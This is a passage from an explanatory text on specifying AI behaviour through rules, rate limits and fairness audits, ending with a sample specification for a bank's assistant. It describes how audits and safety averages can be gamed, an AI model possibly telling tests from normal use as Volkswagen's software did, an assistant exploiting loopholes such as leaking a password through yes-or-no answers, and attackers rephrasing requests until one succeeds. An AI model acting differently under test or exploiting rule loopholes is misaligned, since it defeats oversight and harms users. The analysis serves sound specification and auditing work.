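Checking every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical. If a group can be defined by any subset of 18 protected attributes, there are 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, groups. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a badly treated subgroup is computationally equivalent to a learning problem. Roughly, if a model can predict from protected attributes alone who will be refused, the people it picks out are a subgroup with a high refusal rate. In the worst case this problem is too hard to solve in a reasonable time, but ordinary learning methods often work in practice. The researchers used simple regression to search a crime dataset for unfair treatment of groups defined by 18 attributes.

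An imperfect classifier can't be fair to every possible subgroup because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, it is unfair to the group of everyone it misclassified. An auditor therefore has to decide in advance which kinds of groups count. The auditor could also weight each gap by the size of the group, which prevents alarms about a handful of people but allows worse treatment of small minorities. Checking for these gaps also requires data on protected attributes, which many companies don't collect.

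A fairness gap can also shrink without helping anyone. If an assistant gives wrong answers to 2% of English speakers and 6% of Spanish speakers, its developer can close the gap by raising the English error rate to 6%. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) warns that an audit can record this change as an improvement, and proposes nine items that every audit should disclose. Publishing each group's error rate before and after the change would expose the problem.

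### Passing a fairness audit

An audit is easier to manipulate when the company supplies the data. Suppose a bank approves 50% of group A and 33.6% of group B, a ratio of 0.67, and the auditor requires at least 0.8. The bank must submit the records of 500 applicants from each group. A typical random sample would include 250 approved applicants from group A and 168 from group B. If the bank swaps 18 approved applicants from group A for refused ones and makes 18 opposite swaps in group B, the ratio rises to 0.80. This changes only 36 of the 1,000 records, and each group's approval rate stays within the normal range for a random sample. About one random sample in 100 would pass without any swaps, so a bank that drew 100 samples would more likely than not find one to submit.

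In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) tested more sophisticated versions of this on seven datasets. In their setup, a supervisor with access to the full data uses seven statistical tests to check whether the company's sample is representative. The table gives the highest ratios the researchers achieved without failing any test.

| Dataset | True ratio | Sample of 10% | Sample of 20% |
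|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Adult census income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |

The manipulation raised the ratio to 0.8 on three datasets. In two of them the true ratio was already fairly close to 0.8, and in the fraud data only about 1% of outcomes were positive, so changing a few records was enough. On the other four datasets, the tests kept the ratio far below the threshold. Lafargue and colleagues recommend larger samples, several different tests, and not letting the company choose the sample freely. The auditor or supervisor then needs access to the full dataset, which companies may resist to protect privacy or trade secrets.

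Even if the auditor picks the cases, the company can change its model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much unfairness a company can add if its new model only has to give the same answers on the audited cases. The gap in approval rates can grow by at least

(N − k)/s,

where k is the number of audited cases, s is the size of the larger group, and N is the number of decisions that would widen the gap if reversed. These are refusals in the favored group and approvals in the other. In the loan table from the discussion of fairness measures, the bank refused 50 people in group A and approved 25 in group B, so N is 75. If the auditor checks 25 of these 75 decisions, the bank can still reverse the other 50 and widen the gap from 25 percentage points to 75.

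This is a worst case, because it assumes the company wants to be as unfair as possible and can change any decision the auditor didn't check. In experiments with real classifiers, Verma and colleagues found less room for manipulation, and larger audits reduced it further but didn't eliminate it. The better remedy is to sample the decisions the deployed system makes, at times the company can't predict. The auditor needs continuing access to the system for this and has to keep paying for it.

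### Violations where they do the most harm

A compliance rate of 99.9% permits 1,000 violations per million cases and doesn't restrict which cases those are. They could be 1,000 minor errors spread across all users, or 1,000 dangerous answers to people in medical emergencies.

Serious violations can be the most expensive to prevent, so an operator that meets its target at the lowest cost may leave them in place. Suppose an operator's assistant handles 1,000 equally common kinds of request and always fails on any kind that has no safeguard. A safeguard costs $1,000 for each of 999 kinds, but $500,000 for requests from people in crisis, because it requires trained staff. The operator can leave one kind unprotected and still meet a 99.9% target. Leaving out the crisis safeguard brings the total cost to $999,000, while leaving out any other brings it to almost $1.5 million. Training that maximizes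 performance under such a limit tends to do the same, because it uses the permitted violations where compliance would reduce performance the most.

Basak and Shapiro, in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), prove a result of this kind for investors. Their investor maximizes expected utility, but wealth may fall below a certain floor with probability at most α. This is a chance constraint, which banks call a value-at-risk limit. The best strategy has three parts:

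- In good markets, the investor stays above the floor and the limit makes no difference.
- In moderately bad markets, the investor buys just enough protection to end up at the floor.
- In the worst markets, which have a total probability of exactly α, the investor buys no protection.

Protection against the worst markets is the most expensive, and a crash counts the same as any other loss under the limit. Paying for protection against moderately bad markets also leaves the investor with less money in a crash, so the largest losses are bigger than they would be without the limit.

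Whether a chance constraint makes the worst cases worse depends on what the system maximizes and what it would have done without the constraint. *Non-concave optimal investment with Value-at-Risk constraint* (2018) studies a life insurer run for its shareholders, who gain nothing from protecting policyholders in bad markets. In that setting, a value-at-risk limit leaves policyholders better off because it makes the insurer protect them in more of the bad outcomes.

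A limit on an average has a different weakness, because very safe answers can offset dangerous ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". Each answer gets a harm score, and a score of zero or less counts as safe. If one answer scores −10 and another scores 5, their average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. The same kind of offsetting allowed the rover to enter a tunnel it predicted would be rocky.

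In one experiment, the starting model already met the average limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under that limit didn't make it safer.

Safe RLHF limits only the average cost of a model's answers. Training a small Llama model this way brought the average down to −6.9, well within the limit, but 23% of answers were still unsafe. Peng and colleagues replace each cost C with max(C, 0), so that a safe answer counts as zero however safe it is and can't offset an unsafe one. This reduced the share of unsafe answers to 9%. On a mostly different set of prompts, GPT-4 judged 54% of the Safe RLHF model's answers unsafe, compared with 31% for the new method. The change clearly helps, but the training aimed for no unsafe answers and fell well short of that.

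Failures can also cluster when the system isn't being optimized to stay within a limit. OpenAI says ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges than in long ones. For example, the model may refer someone to a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that violates its safeguards. An average over all conversations would mostly reflect the short ones.

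### Users who search for failures

A failure rate measured on ordinary traffic covers requests from people who aren't trying to cause a failure, but an attacker can keep trying. If each new phrasing of a forbidden request succeeds with probability 0.1%, independently of the others, an attacker who tries 1,000 phrasings has a 63% chance of at least one success. If that phrasing then works every time, the attacker can reuse it and share it with others.

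Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an early example. Peng and colleagues recount how hostile users led it to post racist and sexually explicit messages until the company removed it. Tests on friendly conversations would have revealed little about this risk.

Attackers can also make a rate look better. Suppose 100 of 10,000 attacks succeed in one week, a success rate of 1%. If the next week brings the same attacks plus 90,000 crude ones that all fail, the rate falls to 0.1%, even though 100 attacks still succeed. A limit on refusals can help attackers too. If an assistant has to stop refusing once it reaches its limit, attackers can use up that limit by provoking refusals of harmless requests, leaving the assistant less able to refuse harmful ones.

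When the concern is attackers, a more useful measure is how much time and skill they need to find a failure they can trigger repeatedly. An operator can pay specialists to attack the system for a fixed period and require that none of them makes it cause certain harms. This is expensive, and the result depends on how good the specialists are. The result also goes out of date as attackers learn, so the operator has to repeat the test.

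### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016 with software that detected emissions tests and turned on full emissions controls only while they lasted, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The vehicles met their emissions limits only during tests. In normal driving, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

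Volkswagen's software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. According to the EPA's notice of violation, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, these inputs precisely tracked the official test procedure. Repeating that procedure on thousands more cars would have produced more passes. The measurements were accurate, but they all came from test drives, which the software could distinguish from all other driving.

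Independent measurement exposed the problem. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, researchers at West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, first raised questions about the cars' emissions. Volkswagen later agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

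The EPA responded by adding tests that carmakers couldn't prepare for. Bunker's letter *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* (2015) told manufacturers to expect extra tests under any driving conditions reasonably likely in normal use. Good Morning America reported that an EPA official said the agency would not tell carmakers what the tests were. The letter warned that the tests could prolong certification and add mileage to the test vehicles.

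Keeping tests secret makes it harder to design a product just to pass them, but this works only if the product can't distinguish the tests from normal use. AI models can pose the same problem without anyone programming them to detect tests. Secrecy also disadvantages honest developers, who can't check in advance whether they will pass and can't easily dispute a result. And each time an auditor explains a failure, the developer learns something about the tests, so the auditor has to keep creating new ones.

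### What other safeguards cost

Severity weights prevent a system from treating every violation alike. If a minor violation counts as 1 point and a severe one as 100, a limit of 1,000 points per million cases permits at most ten severe violations, instead of the 1,000 it would permit if both counted as 1 point. But the weights are hard to choose. If a severe violation does 1,000 times as much harm as a minor one, those ten do as much harm as 10,000 minor ones, ten times what the limit was supposed to allow. Training under such a limit would also favor any violation whose weight is too low for the benefit it brings.

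A separate limit for each category of harm stops one category from using up the whole allowance. It also requires much more testing. By the rule of three, supporting a limit of 0.1% in each of 20 categories takes about 60,000 tests with no failures. A kind of harm that nobody anticipated has no category, so the developer still needs a limit on the total.

Tail constraints measure how large the worst losses are, which chance constraints do not. In its 2016 market risk rules, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced value-at-risk with expected shortfall, its name for the tail average. Its revised standard, *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*, kept the change. But a few severe cases largely determine the tail average, so it depends on how accurately a grader scored them.

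An absolute limit on the number of violations can't be diluted. In the example with medication questions, a cap of 40 violations would reject the assistant no matter how many spelling corrections the developer added. But, as with a fixed risk budget for a growing fleet, the permitted rate falls as more people use the assistant. A company could also split one product into two and claim a separate cap for each, so the cap should cover everything the company operates.

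### How people get around rules

Per-action rules have weaknesses of their own, so the fair comparison is between a rate that people manipulate and a rule that people manipulate. The bank's rule against revealing passwords illustrates three ways around a rule:

- **A loophole.** The assistant sends a stranger a link for resetting the password. It hasn't revealed the password, but the stranger can now get into the account.
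- **Literal compliance.** The bank adds a rule that the assistant must warn customers before it changes their login details. The assistant puts the warning on page 40 of an attached document.
- **Harm in permitted steps.** The assistant answers yes-or-no questions about the password. Twenty answers are enough to pick out one password from a million, but no single answer reveals it.

A history-dependent rule can address harm done in steps. OpenAI notes that signs of danger can be spread across messages or buried in ordinary conversation, where a check on each message could miss them. It developed safety summaries to help ChatGPT recognize such context, and found that users in everyday chats had no meaningful preference between responses with and without them. But the system has to keep sensitive information about its users, and the rule can miss steps split across several accounts. It also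 doesn't help if nobody recognizes the pattern, as with share trades that each look random but together encode a program.

The wording of a rule can also be disputed. After the Volkswagen case, about 1.6 million people in Britain joined lawsuits accusing other carmakers of using illegal "defeat devices". In July 2026, the High Court in London rejected most of the main allegations against five manufacturers, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026). The judge held that the term covers only devices intended to make emissions controls work differently when they detect a test, or that do so for an impermissible purpose. On this reading, a car without a defeat device can still pollute more on the road than in the laboratory. The manufacturers argue that emissions controls may lawfully work differently in some conditions, while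 the claimants' lawyers say that courts elsewhere in Europe interpret the law more broadly. Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026) reports that the court refused the claimants permission to appeal in October.

Broader wording closes loopholes but also forbids more behavior that is harmless. A rule against saying anything that could help someone guess a password would stop the assistant from explaining that passwords must contain a digit.

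A loophole can do more damage than the violations a rate limit allows. A limit of 0.1% caps how often the system can do what the limit forbids, but anyone who finds a loophole can use it any number of times without a recorded violation. Rate limits can have loopholes because they depend on a definition of a violation, which is itself a rule about single cases. If the bank limits how often its assistant reveals passwords, neither the reset link nor the yes-or-no answers will count toward the limit.

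The bank can avoid this by measuring outcomes, such as stolen accounts per million customers. That figure doesn't depend on how the assistant gave access away, so it would reflect all three ways around the rule. But it rises only after customers have lost their accounts, and it includes thefts that had nothing to do with the assistant.

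## When should a specification use rules, distributional constraints or both?

Rules and rate limits can both be gamed, so a specification shouldn't rely on only one of them. A rule suits a harm that is irreversible or unacceptable even once. A distributional constraint suits failures that no developer can eliminate, and harms that arise only from many actions combined. A specification also needs a rule to define what counts as a violation before it can limit the rate of violations, and if a system will sometimes break a rule, the specification needs to limit how often.

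### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how the companies want their models to behave. Both mostly give guidance on individual responses.

OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the new version reorganizes the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared it with the previous version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the absolute prohibitions unchanged and the ranking of instructions fundamentally the same.

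Those prohibitions, which OpenAI calls red lines, cover the most severe harms. The October 2025 version, for example, rules out any use of OpenAI's models to help create biological or nuclear weapons (OpenAI, 2025). Root-level rules, which have the most authority, bind the model regardless of what a developer or user tells it. Anthropic has a short list of hard constraints for the same purpose, including one against meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). Claude is supposed to follow these constraints even if someone has convinced it that ethics requires otherwise.

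Most of the remaining guidance asks for judgment about each case. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes "decision rubrics", which list considerations without turning them into a mechanical rule. For example, an agent whose work has side effects should prefer reversible steps, keep its actions in proportion to the task and avoid unpleasant surprises, while still finishing reasonably fast. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) go further and generally prefer good judgment to strict rules. They worry that a rule can teach a model more than its author intended. A model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the people it talks to.

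### Reasoning over everyone who might ask

The constitution also contains a third kind of guidance. Claude usually can't verify who is writing, so it is supposed to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message in that context and choose the response that would be best across all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Others are fine to answer even if most senders have bad intentions, because the answer can do little harm.

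Suppose a million people ask the same question and 100 of them are malicious. A full answer is worth $1 to each of the 999,900 honest askers. The right response depends on how much additional harm the answer lets each malicious asker do.

| | Lower harm | Higher harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per malicious asker | $500 | $1 million |
| Total benefit to honest askers | $999,900 | $999,900 |
| Total harm | $50,000 | $100 million |
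| Better response | Answer | Refuse |

The break-even point is $9,999 of harm per malicious asker. A partial answer can be better than either a full answer or a refusal. If leaving out some details keeps 80% of the benefit and only 0.1% of the higher harm, the benefit is about $800,000 and the harm $100,000, so the partial answer is better than refusing.

This reasoning uses a distribution over users, but it produces a rule for one input. Everyone who sends the message gets the same kind of response, and an examiner can check a single response against the rule. Limiting how often the model answers would instead give worse results. If the model answered half of these requests at random, it would refuse half of the honest askers in the lower-harm case and still cause $50 million of harm in the higher-harm case. Net benefit is proportional to the share of requests answered, so the best share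 is always all or none. Malicious askers could also repeat the question until they got an answer.

The weak point is the estimate of who is asking, which can become wrong once people learn how the model decides. Suppose 1% of the honest askers are nurses, and the model answers only people who say they are nurses. If all 100 malicious askers learn to say so too, the model answers them and only 9,999 honest askers, and the break-even point falls from $9,999 to about $100. A response that depends on an unverifiable claim therefore has to be acceptable even after malicious askers learn to make that claim.

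OpenAI gives a related reason for writing explicit rules. A model has access only to the current conversation, which rarely reveals the user's full situation or intent. A rule can settle many similar cases in advance, which makes the model's answers more predictable.

### Are the reported rates binding?

Neither company expects its models to follow its document perfectly. OpenAI gives several reasons, including that training can't cover every situation and that a model can learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons. Models therefore sometimes break even rules that say "never", and the companies publish some of the failure rates. The figures given earlier, such as Fable 5.1's 99.53% harmless responses and GPT-5's 91% compliance, can't be used to rank the models because each comes from a different set of prompts. They are also measurements rather than limits that the companies have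 promised to stay within.

OpenAI also measures how well its models follow the Model Spec as a whole, using tests that *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced in March. The tests are meant to cover as many of the document's statements as possible, with a few representative examples each. They are therefore good for finding neglected rules, but their scores don't measure how often a model complies in real conversations.

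OpenAI has used a rate as an alarm. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of its o4-mini model after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected more content flags, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The notes don't include the number of flags or the level that triggered the decision.

The firmest published thresholds concern what a model can do rather than how often it misbehaves. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. Like this threshold, a limit on refusals or harmful answers would need a definite trigger and a consequence.

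### The case for rules

A system can check an action against a rule before taking it. The bank's assistant, for example, can withhold a reply that contains a password, but a limit on the monthly rate of leaked passwords doesn't identify which reply to withhold.

Rules also make a model's behavior easier to predict. Askell and colleagues prefer judgment but acknowledge this advantage, and they add that rules make violations easier to identify and models harder to manipulate into behaving badly. They think rules make most sense when errors would be very serious, when a model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to keep pressuring the model. For example, someone who knows that a model weighs each request for help with a weapon has a reason to try another argument, and a prohibition removes most of that incentive.

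A rule also makes it easier to assign responsibility for an incident. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held an airline liable for a single wrong answer its chatbot gave a passenger about bereavement fares. If the only requirement had been that 99% of answers be correct, the chatbot could have given that answer without violating it.

The choice between a rule and a distributional constraint matters most to the person who was harmed. If a bank's assistant gives away a customer's savings, the bank can justify keeping it running by showing that such failures are within the permitted rate, but that doesn't give the customer a reason to bear the loss. Under a rule, every failure is a breach that calls for a remedy, however rare.

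### Can a low risk be justified to the person it harms?

Philosophers have debated this question within contractualism, the view that an action is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare individuals' complaints without adding them up, so a million small benefits can't outweigh one death. They disagree about how to count a risk.

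T. M. Scanlon took the ex post view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On this view, a complaint has the full weight of the harm, however unlikely that harm was. On the ex ante view, the weight depends on the risk each person faced when the decision was made. Johann Frick defends the ex ante view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) with an example about a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralyzed leg. The other gives each child a 0.1% chance of death and otherwise leaves them unharmed, so about 1,000 children will die.

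The ex post view favors the first vaccine, because a dead child has a stronger complaint than a child with a limp. Frick favors the second. A parent with one child could reasonably choose it for that child's sake, and he argues that making the same choice for a million children is justifiable to each of them. The ex post view could also forbid much of ordinary life. For example, air travel will eventually kill someone on the ground, and no single passenger gains enough from a flight to outweigh a death.

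Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve had already made a strong argument against the ex ante approach in *Decide As You Would With Full Information!* (2013). If the doctors knew which 1,000 children would die, those children would face certain death so that others could avoid a limp, and even Frick would then choose the first vaccine. The doctors know they would make this choice whichever names they learned, so it is hard to see why not knowing the names should reverse it. Frick's supporters can reply that while the names are unknown, each child accepts a risk for their own benefit, and nobody is sacrificed for anyone else.

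Frick requires each stage of a plan to be justifiable to everyone when it happens, so he rejects some risks that are in everyone's interest beforehand. Suppose researchers pick people by lot for a fatal experiment that will save many more lives. The lottery improves everyone's chance of survival, but after the draw the researchers would have to kill a particular person who gains nothing from it. Ho and colleagues' rover is similar in that it reapplies its damage limit after every observation.

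The ex ante view gives three conditions for an AI system's failure rate to be acceptable. The people who bear the risk must also benefit enough to make it worthwhile for them, the operator must not know in advance whom the system will fail, and the operator must not go ahead if it finds out. A small chance of a wrong answer about bank fees can meet all three. If the bank knows that its assistant fails mainly Spanish speakers, the second condition isn't met. The conditions are also hard to meet when a malicious user harms someone who has never used the system, as in the example with a million askers. Even when the ex ante view justifies running the system, the operator can still owe compensation for the damage.

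### The case for distributional constraints

Many kinds of error cannot be eliminated entirely. If an assistant makes a mistake once in 10 million requests and handles 20 million a day, it will break a rule against that mistake twice a day on average. Taken literally, the rule would require the operator to shut the assistant down. In practice, the operator would tolerate some failures without saying how many, whereas setting a rate limit requires the operator to specify the number.

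Caution has downsides too. Suppose a stricter filter would cut harmful answers from ten per million to one, but would also block another 20,000 harmless answers. If the harmful answers are rude remarks, the stricter filter isn't worth using. If each could kill someone, it probably is worth using. A rule against harmful answers doesn't help the operator choose, because the assistant breaks it with either filter. Writing about refusals, Askell and colleagues similarly regard the risks of an overly cautious model as just as real as those of a harmful one.

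Some harms exist only in aggregate. An assistant might reasonably advise one saver to move money out of a struggling bank. If it gives 100,000 savers the same advice on the same morning, it could cause the bank to fail, even though no individual answer seems wrong. Unequal service to two groups also can't be detected from a single conversation.

A requirement can also fall between a per-action rule and a limit on the overall failure rate. Boero and colleagues limit the probability of failure separately for almost every prompt, so good results on easy prompts can't offset bad results on a difficult one.

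### Admissibility Alignment

*Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) proposes judging an AI system entirely by the distribution of its possible traces. The operator simulates each candidate policy many times in a range of circumstances and estimates its probability of breaking a constraint and its average loss in the worst few percent of runs. A policy is admissible if both estimates are below limits set by the responsible institution. The operator then picks the admissible policy with the highest expected value.

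The proposal combines rules and distributional constraints. A constraint on a trace works like a rule, because a single simulated run can show a violation. The proposal's first limit is distributional and caps how often violations may happen.

In Duffey's example, a system runs for 20 steps. Conditions start normal, but at each step there is a 2% chance that they turn bad for the rest of the run. An aggressive policy earns 1.2 per normal step and a cautious one earns 1. Both lose 2 per bad step, and the aggressive policy loses another 10 when conditions turn bad. A run breaks the constraint if its total is −40 or lower.

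| | Aggressive | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Average total | 8.75 | 8.87 |
| Runs that break the constraint | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of runs | 47.4 | 37.6 |

The cautious policy breaks the constraint only if conditions turn bad at the first step, while the aggressive one breaks it if they turn bad at any of the first four steps. A 5% limit on violations allows only the cautious policy.

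The example shows that two policies with similar averages can have very different risks, but it doesn't show that the test changes the decision. The cautious policy has the slightly higher average, so an operator who looked only at averages would choose it anyway. If the aggressive policy earned 1.3 per normal step instead, its average would be about 10.4, clearly the better of the two. It would still break the constraint in 7.8% of runs, so the 5% limit would reverse the choice.

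The result also depends on the simulation. If conditions really had a 6% chance of turning bad at each step, the cautious policy would break the constraint in 6% of runs and fail the test. Duffey acknowledges this and presents every result as conditional on the simulated circumstances, which the operator has to disclose. He also describes the limits as institutional decisions, not moral facts. Simulation can show what a 5% limit would permit, but the institution still has to justify that limit to the people at risk.

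### Five questions for choosing

Whoever writes a specification can choose the form of each requirement by asking five questions about the harm it should prevent.

1. How severe is one violation? If no plausible benefit to other users could justify it, the requirement should be a prohibition. The calculation with a million askers can help here, because it shows how much harm per misuse outweighs the benefits of answering.
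2. Can anyone reverse it? A rate limit reveals a problem only after some violations have happened. If they are permanent, the system needs a check before it acts, such as a rule or a person's approval. If the operator can correct the error or pay for it, a rate limit with a guaranteed remedy may be enough.
3. Does the harm add up across cases? If it exists only in total, the specification needs a budget, a cap or a comparison between groups. If particular people bear it, each of them also needs protection, because a low total can hide a high risk to one person.
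4. Can the operator measure the quantity in time? A limit of one in a million is useless to someone who can check only 5,000 cases a month. The operator then has to replace it with a stricter rule on something observable. The earlier classification of requirements helps with this, since it separates those that a running count can enforce from those that need repeated trials.
5. Do violations occur together? If they are independent, a limit on the average describes the danger fairly well. If one bad update or one clever prompt can cause thousands at once, the operator also needs a limit on simultaneous failures, gradual releases and an alarm.

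The answers can justify using several forms at once. For example, a harm that is both severe and correlated needs an alarm as well as a prohibition, because the prohibition will sometimes fail.

### A specification for a bank's assistant

Here are the answers for four concerns about the bank's customer service assistant.

| Concern | Severity | Reversible? | Adds up? | Measurable? | Correlated? | Form |
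|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger gets into an account | High | Often not | Yes, but individuals bear it | Too rare to sample | Yes, one trick can work repeatedly | Prohibition |
| The assistant misstates a fee | Low | Yes, by repayment | Yes | Yes | Yes, after a faulty update | Rate limit, remedy and alarm |
| It refuses a harmless request | Low | Usually | Yes | Yes, with human graders | Sometimes | Rate limit |
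| Spanish speakers get worse service | Medium | Partly | Exists only in total | Yes | Yes | Group constraint |

A short specification based on them could read as follows.

1. The assistant never reveals a password or security code, and never helps anyone enter or change an account before that person has passed the identity check.
2. The assistant never sends more than $1,000 from one account in any 30 days without approval from a member of staff.
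3. In each language, the assistant refuses at most 1% of harmless requests per month. Requests that clauses 1 and 2 forbid don't count as harmless.
4. At most 1% of the assistant's statements about fees are wrong in any month. The bank repays every customer who loses money because of one.
5. The refusal rates for English and Spanish speakers differ by at most 0.5 percentage points. The bank may not close the gap by refusing more requests in the better-served language.
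6. Staff check 1,000 randomly chosen statements about fees every day. If 12 or more are wrong, staff answer all questions about fees until someone has found the cause. If anyone confirms a breach of clause 1 or 2, the bank suspends the feature involved immediately.

Clause 1 covers access to the account as well as the password, so it forbids sending a reset link to a stranger. Clause 2 depends on the history, which prevents someone from splitting a large payment into small ones.

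To check clause 3, the bank could have people grade 5,000 randomly chosen harmless requests in each language every month. If the assistant refused at most 38 of the requests in a language, the bank can be 95% confident that the refusal rate for that language is below 1%. Suppose it refused 10 in English and 38 in Spanish. Both languages pass clause 3, but the measured gap is 0.56 points, which is over the limit in clause 5. The true gap could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8 points, so the assistant refuses Spanish speakers more often, but the bank should check more requests before it concludes that the gap is over the limit. The bank could not verify a limit of 0.1 points with samples of this size.

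The alarm in clause 6 works like a control chart. If 0.5% of the statements are wrong on a normal day, it will give a false alarm about twice a year. If that rate triples, it will go off on about four days in five.

The assistant has to follow clauses 1 and 2 in every action. The other clauses bind the bank, which has to fix the assistant if a rate is too high. The assistant shouldn't see the running totals or try to keep them within the limits, because it might then answer a dangerous request to keep its refusals down, or treat a customer differently because of who came before.

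In a conflict, clauses 1 and 2 override the other clauses. If a Spanish speaker who hasn't passed the identity check asks for access to an account, the assistant refuses, even in a month when the bank is failing clause 5. Clause 6 comes next, so the bank can't keep a faulty feature running to avoid inconvenience. Clause 4 overrides clause 3, because a wrong fee costs the customer money, while someone whose question the assistant refuses can still ask the staff.

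The two prohibitions can't conflict, since the assistant can satisfy both by doing nothing. OpenAI relied on the same property in its 2025 document, which tells the model to default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict. Doing nothing no longer guarantees compliance once a specification also contains duties. Suppose the bank adds a duty to block a stolen card within a minute, and a caller who can't pass the identity check reports a theft. Clause 1 forbids any change to the account, but doing nothing could let a thief empty it. The bank should settle this case in advance by allowing the assistant to block a card before the identity check, but not to unblock one. Staff can reverse a mistaken block in minutes, but stolen money may be unrecoverable.
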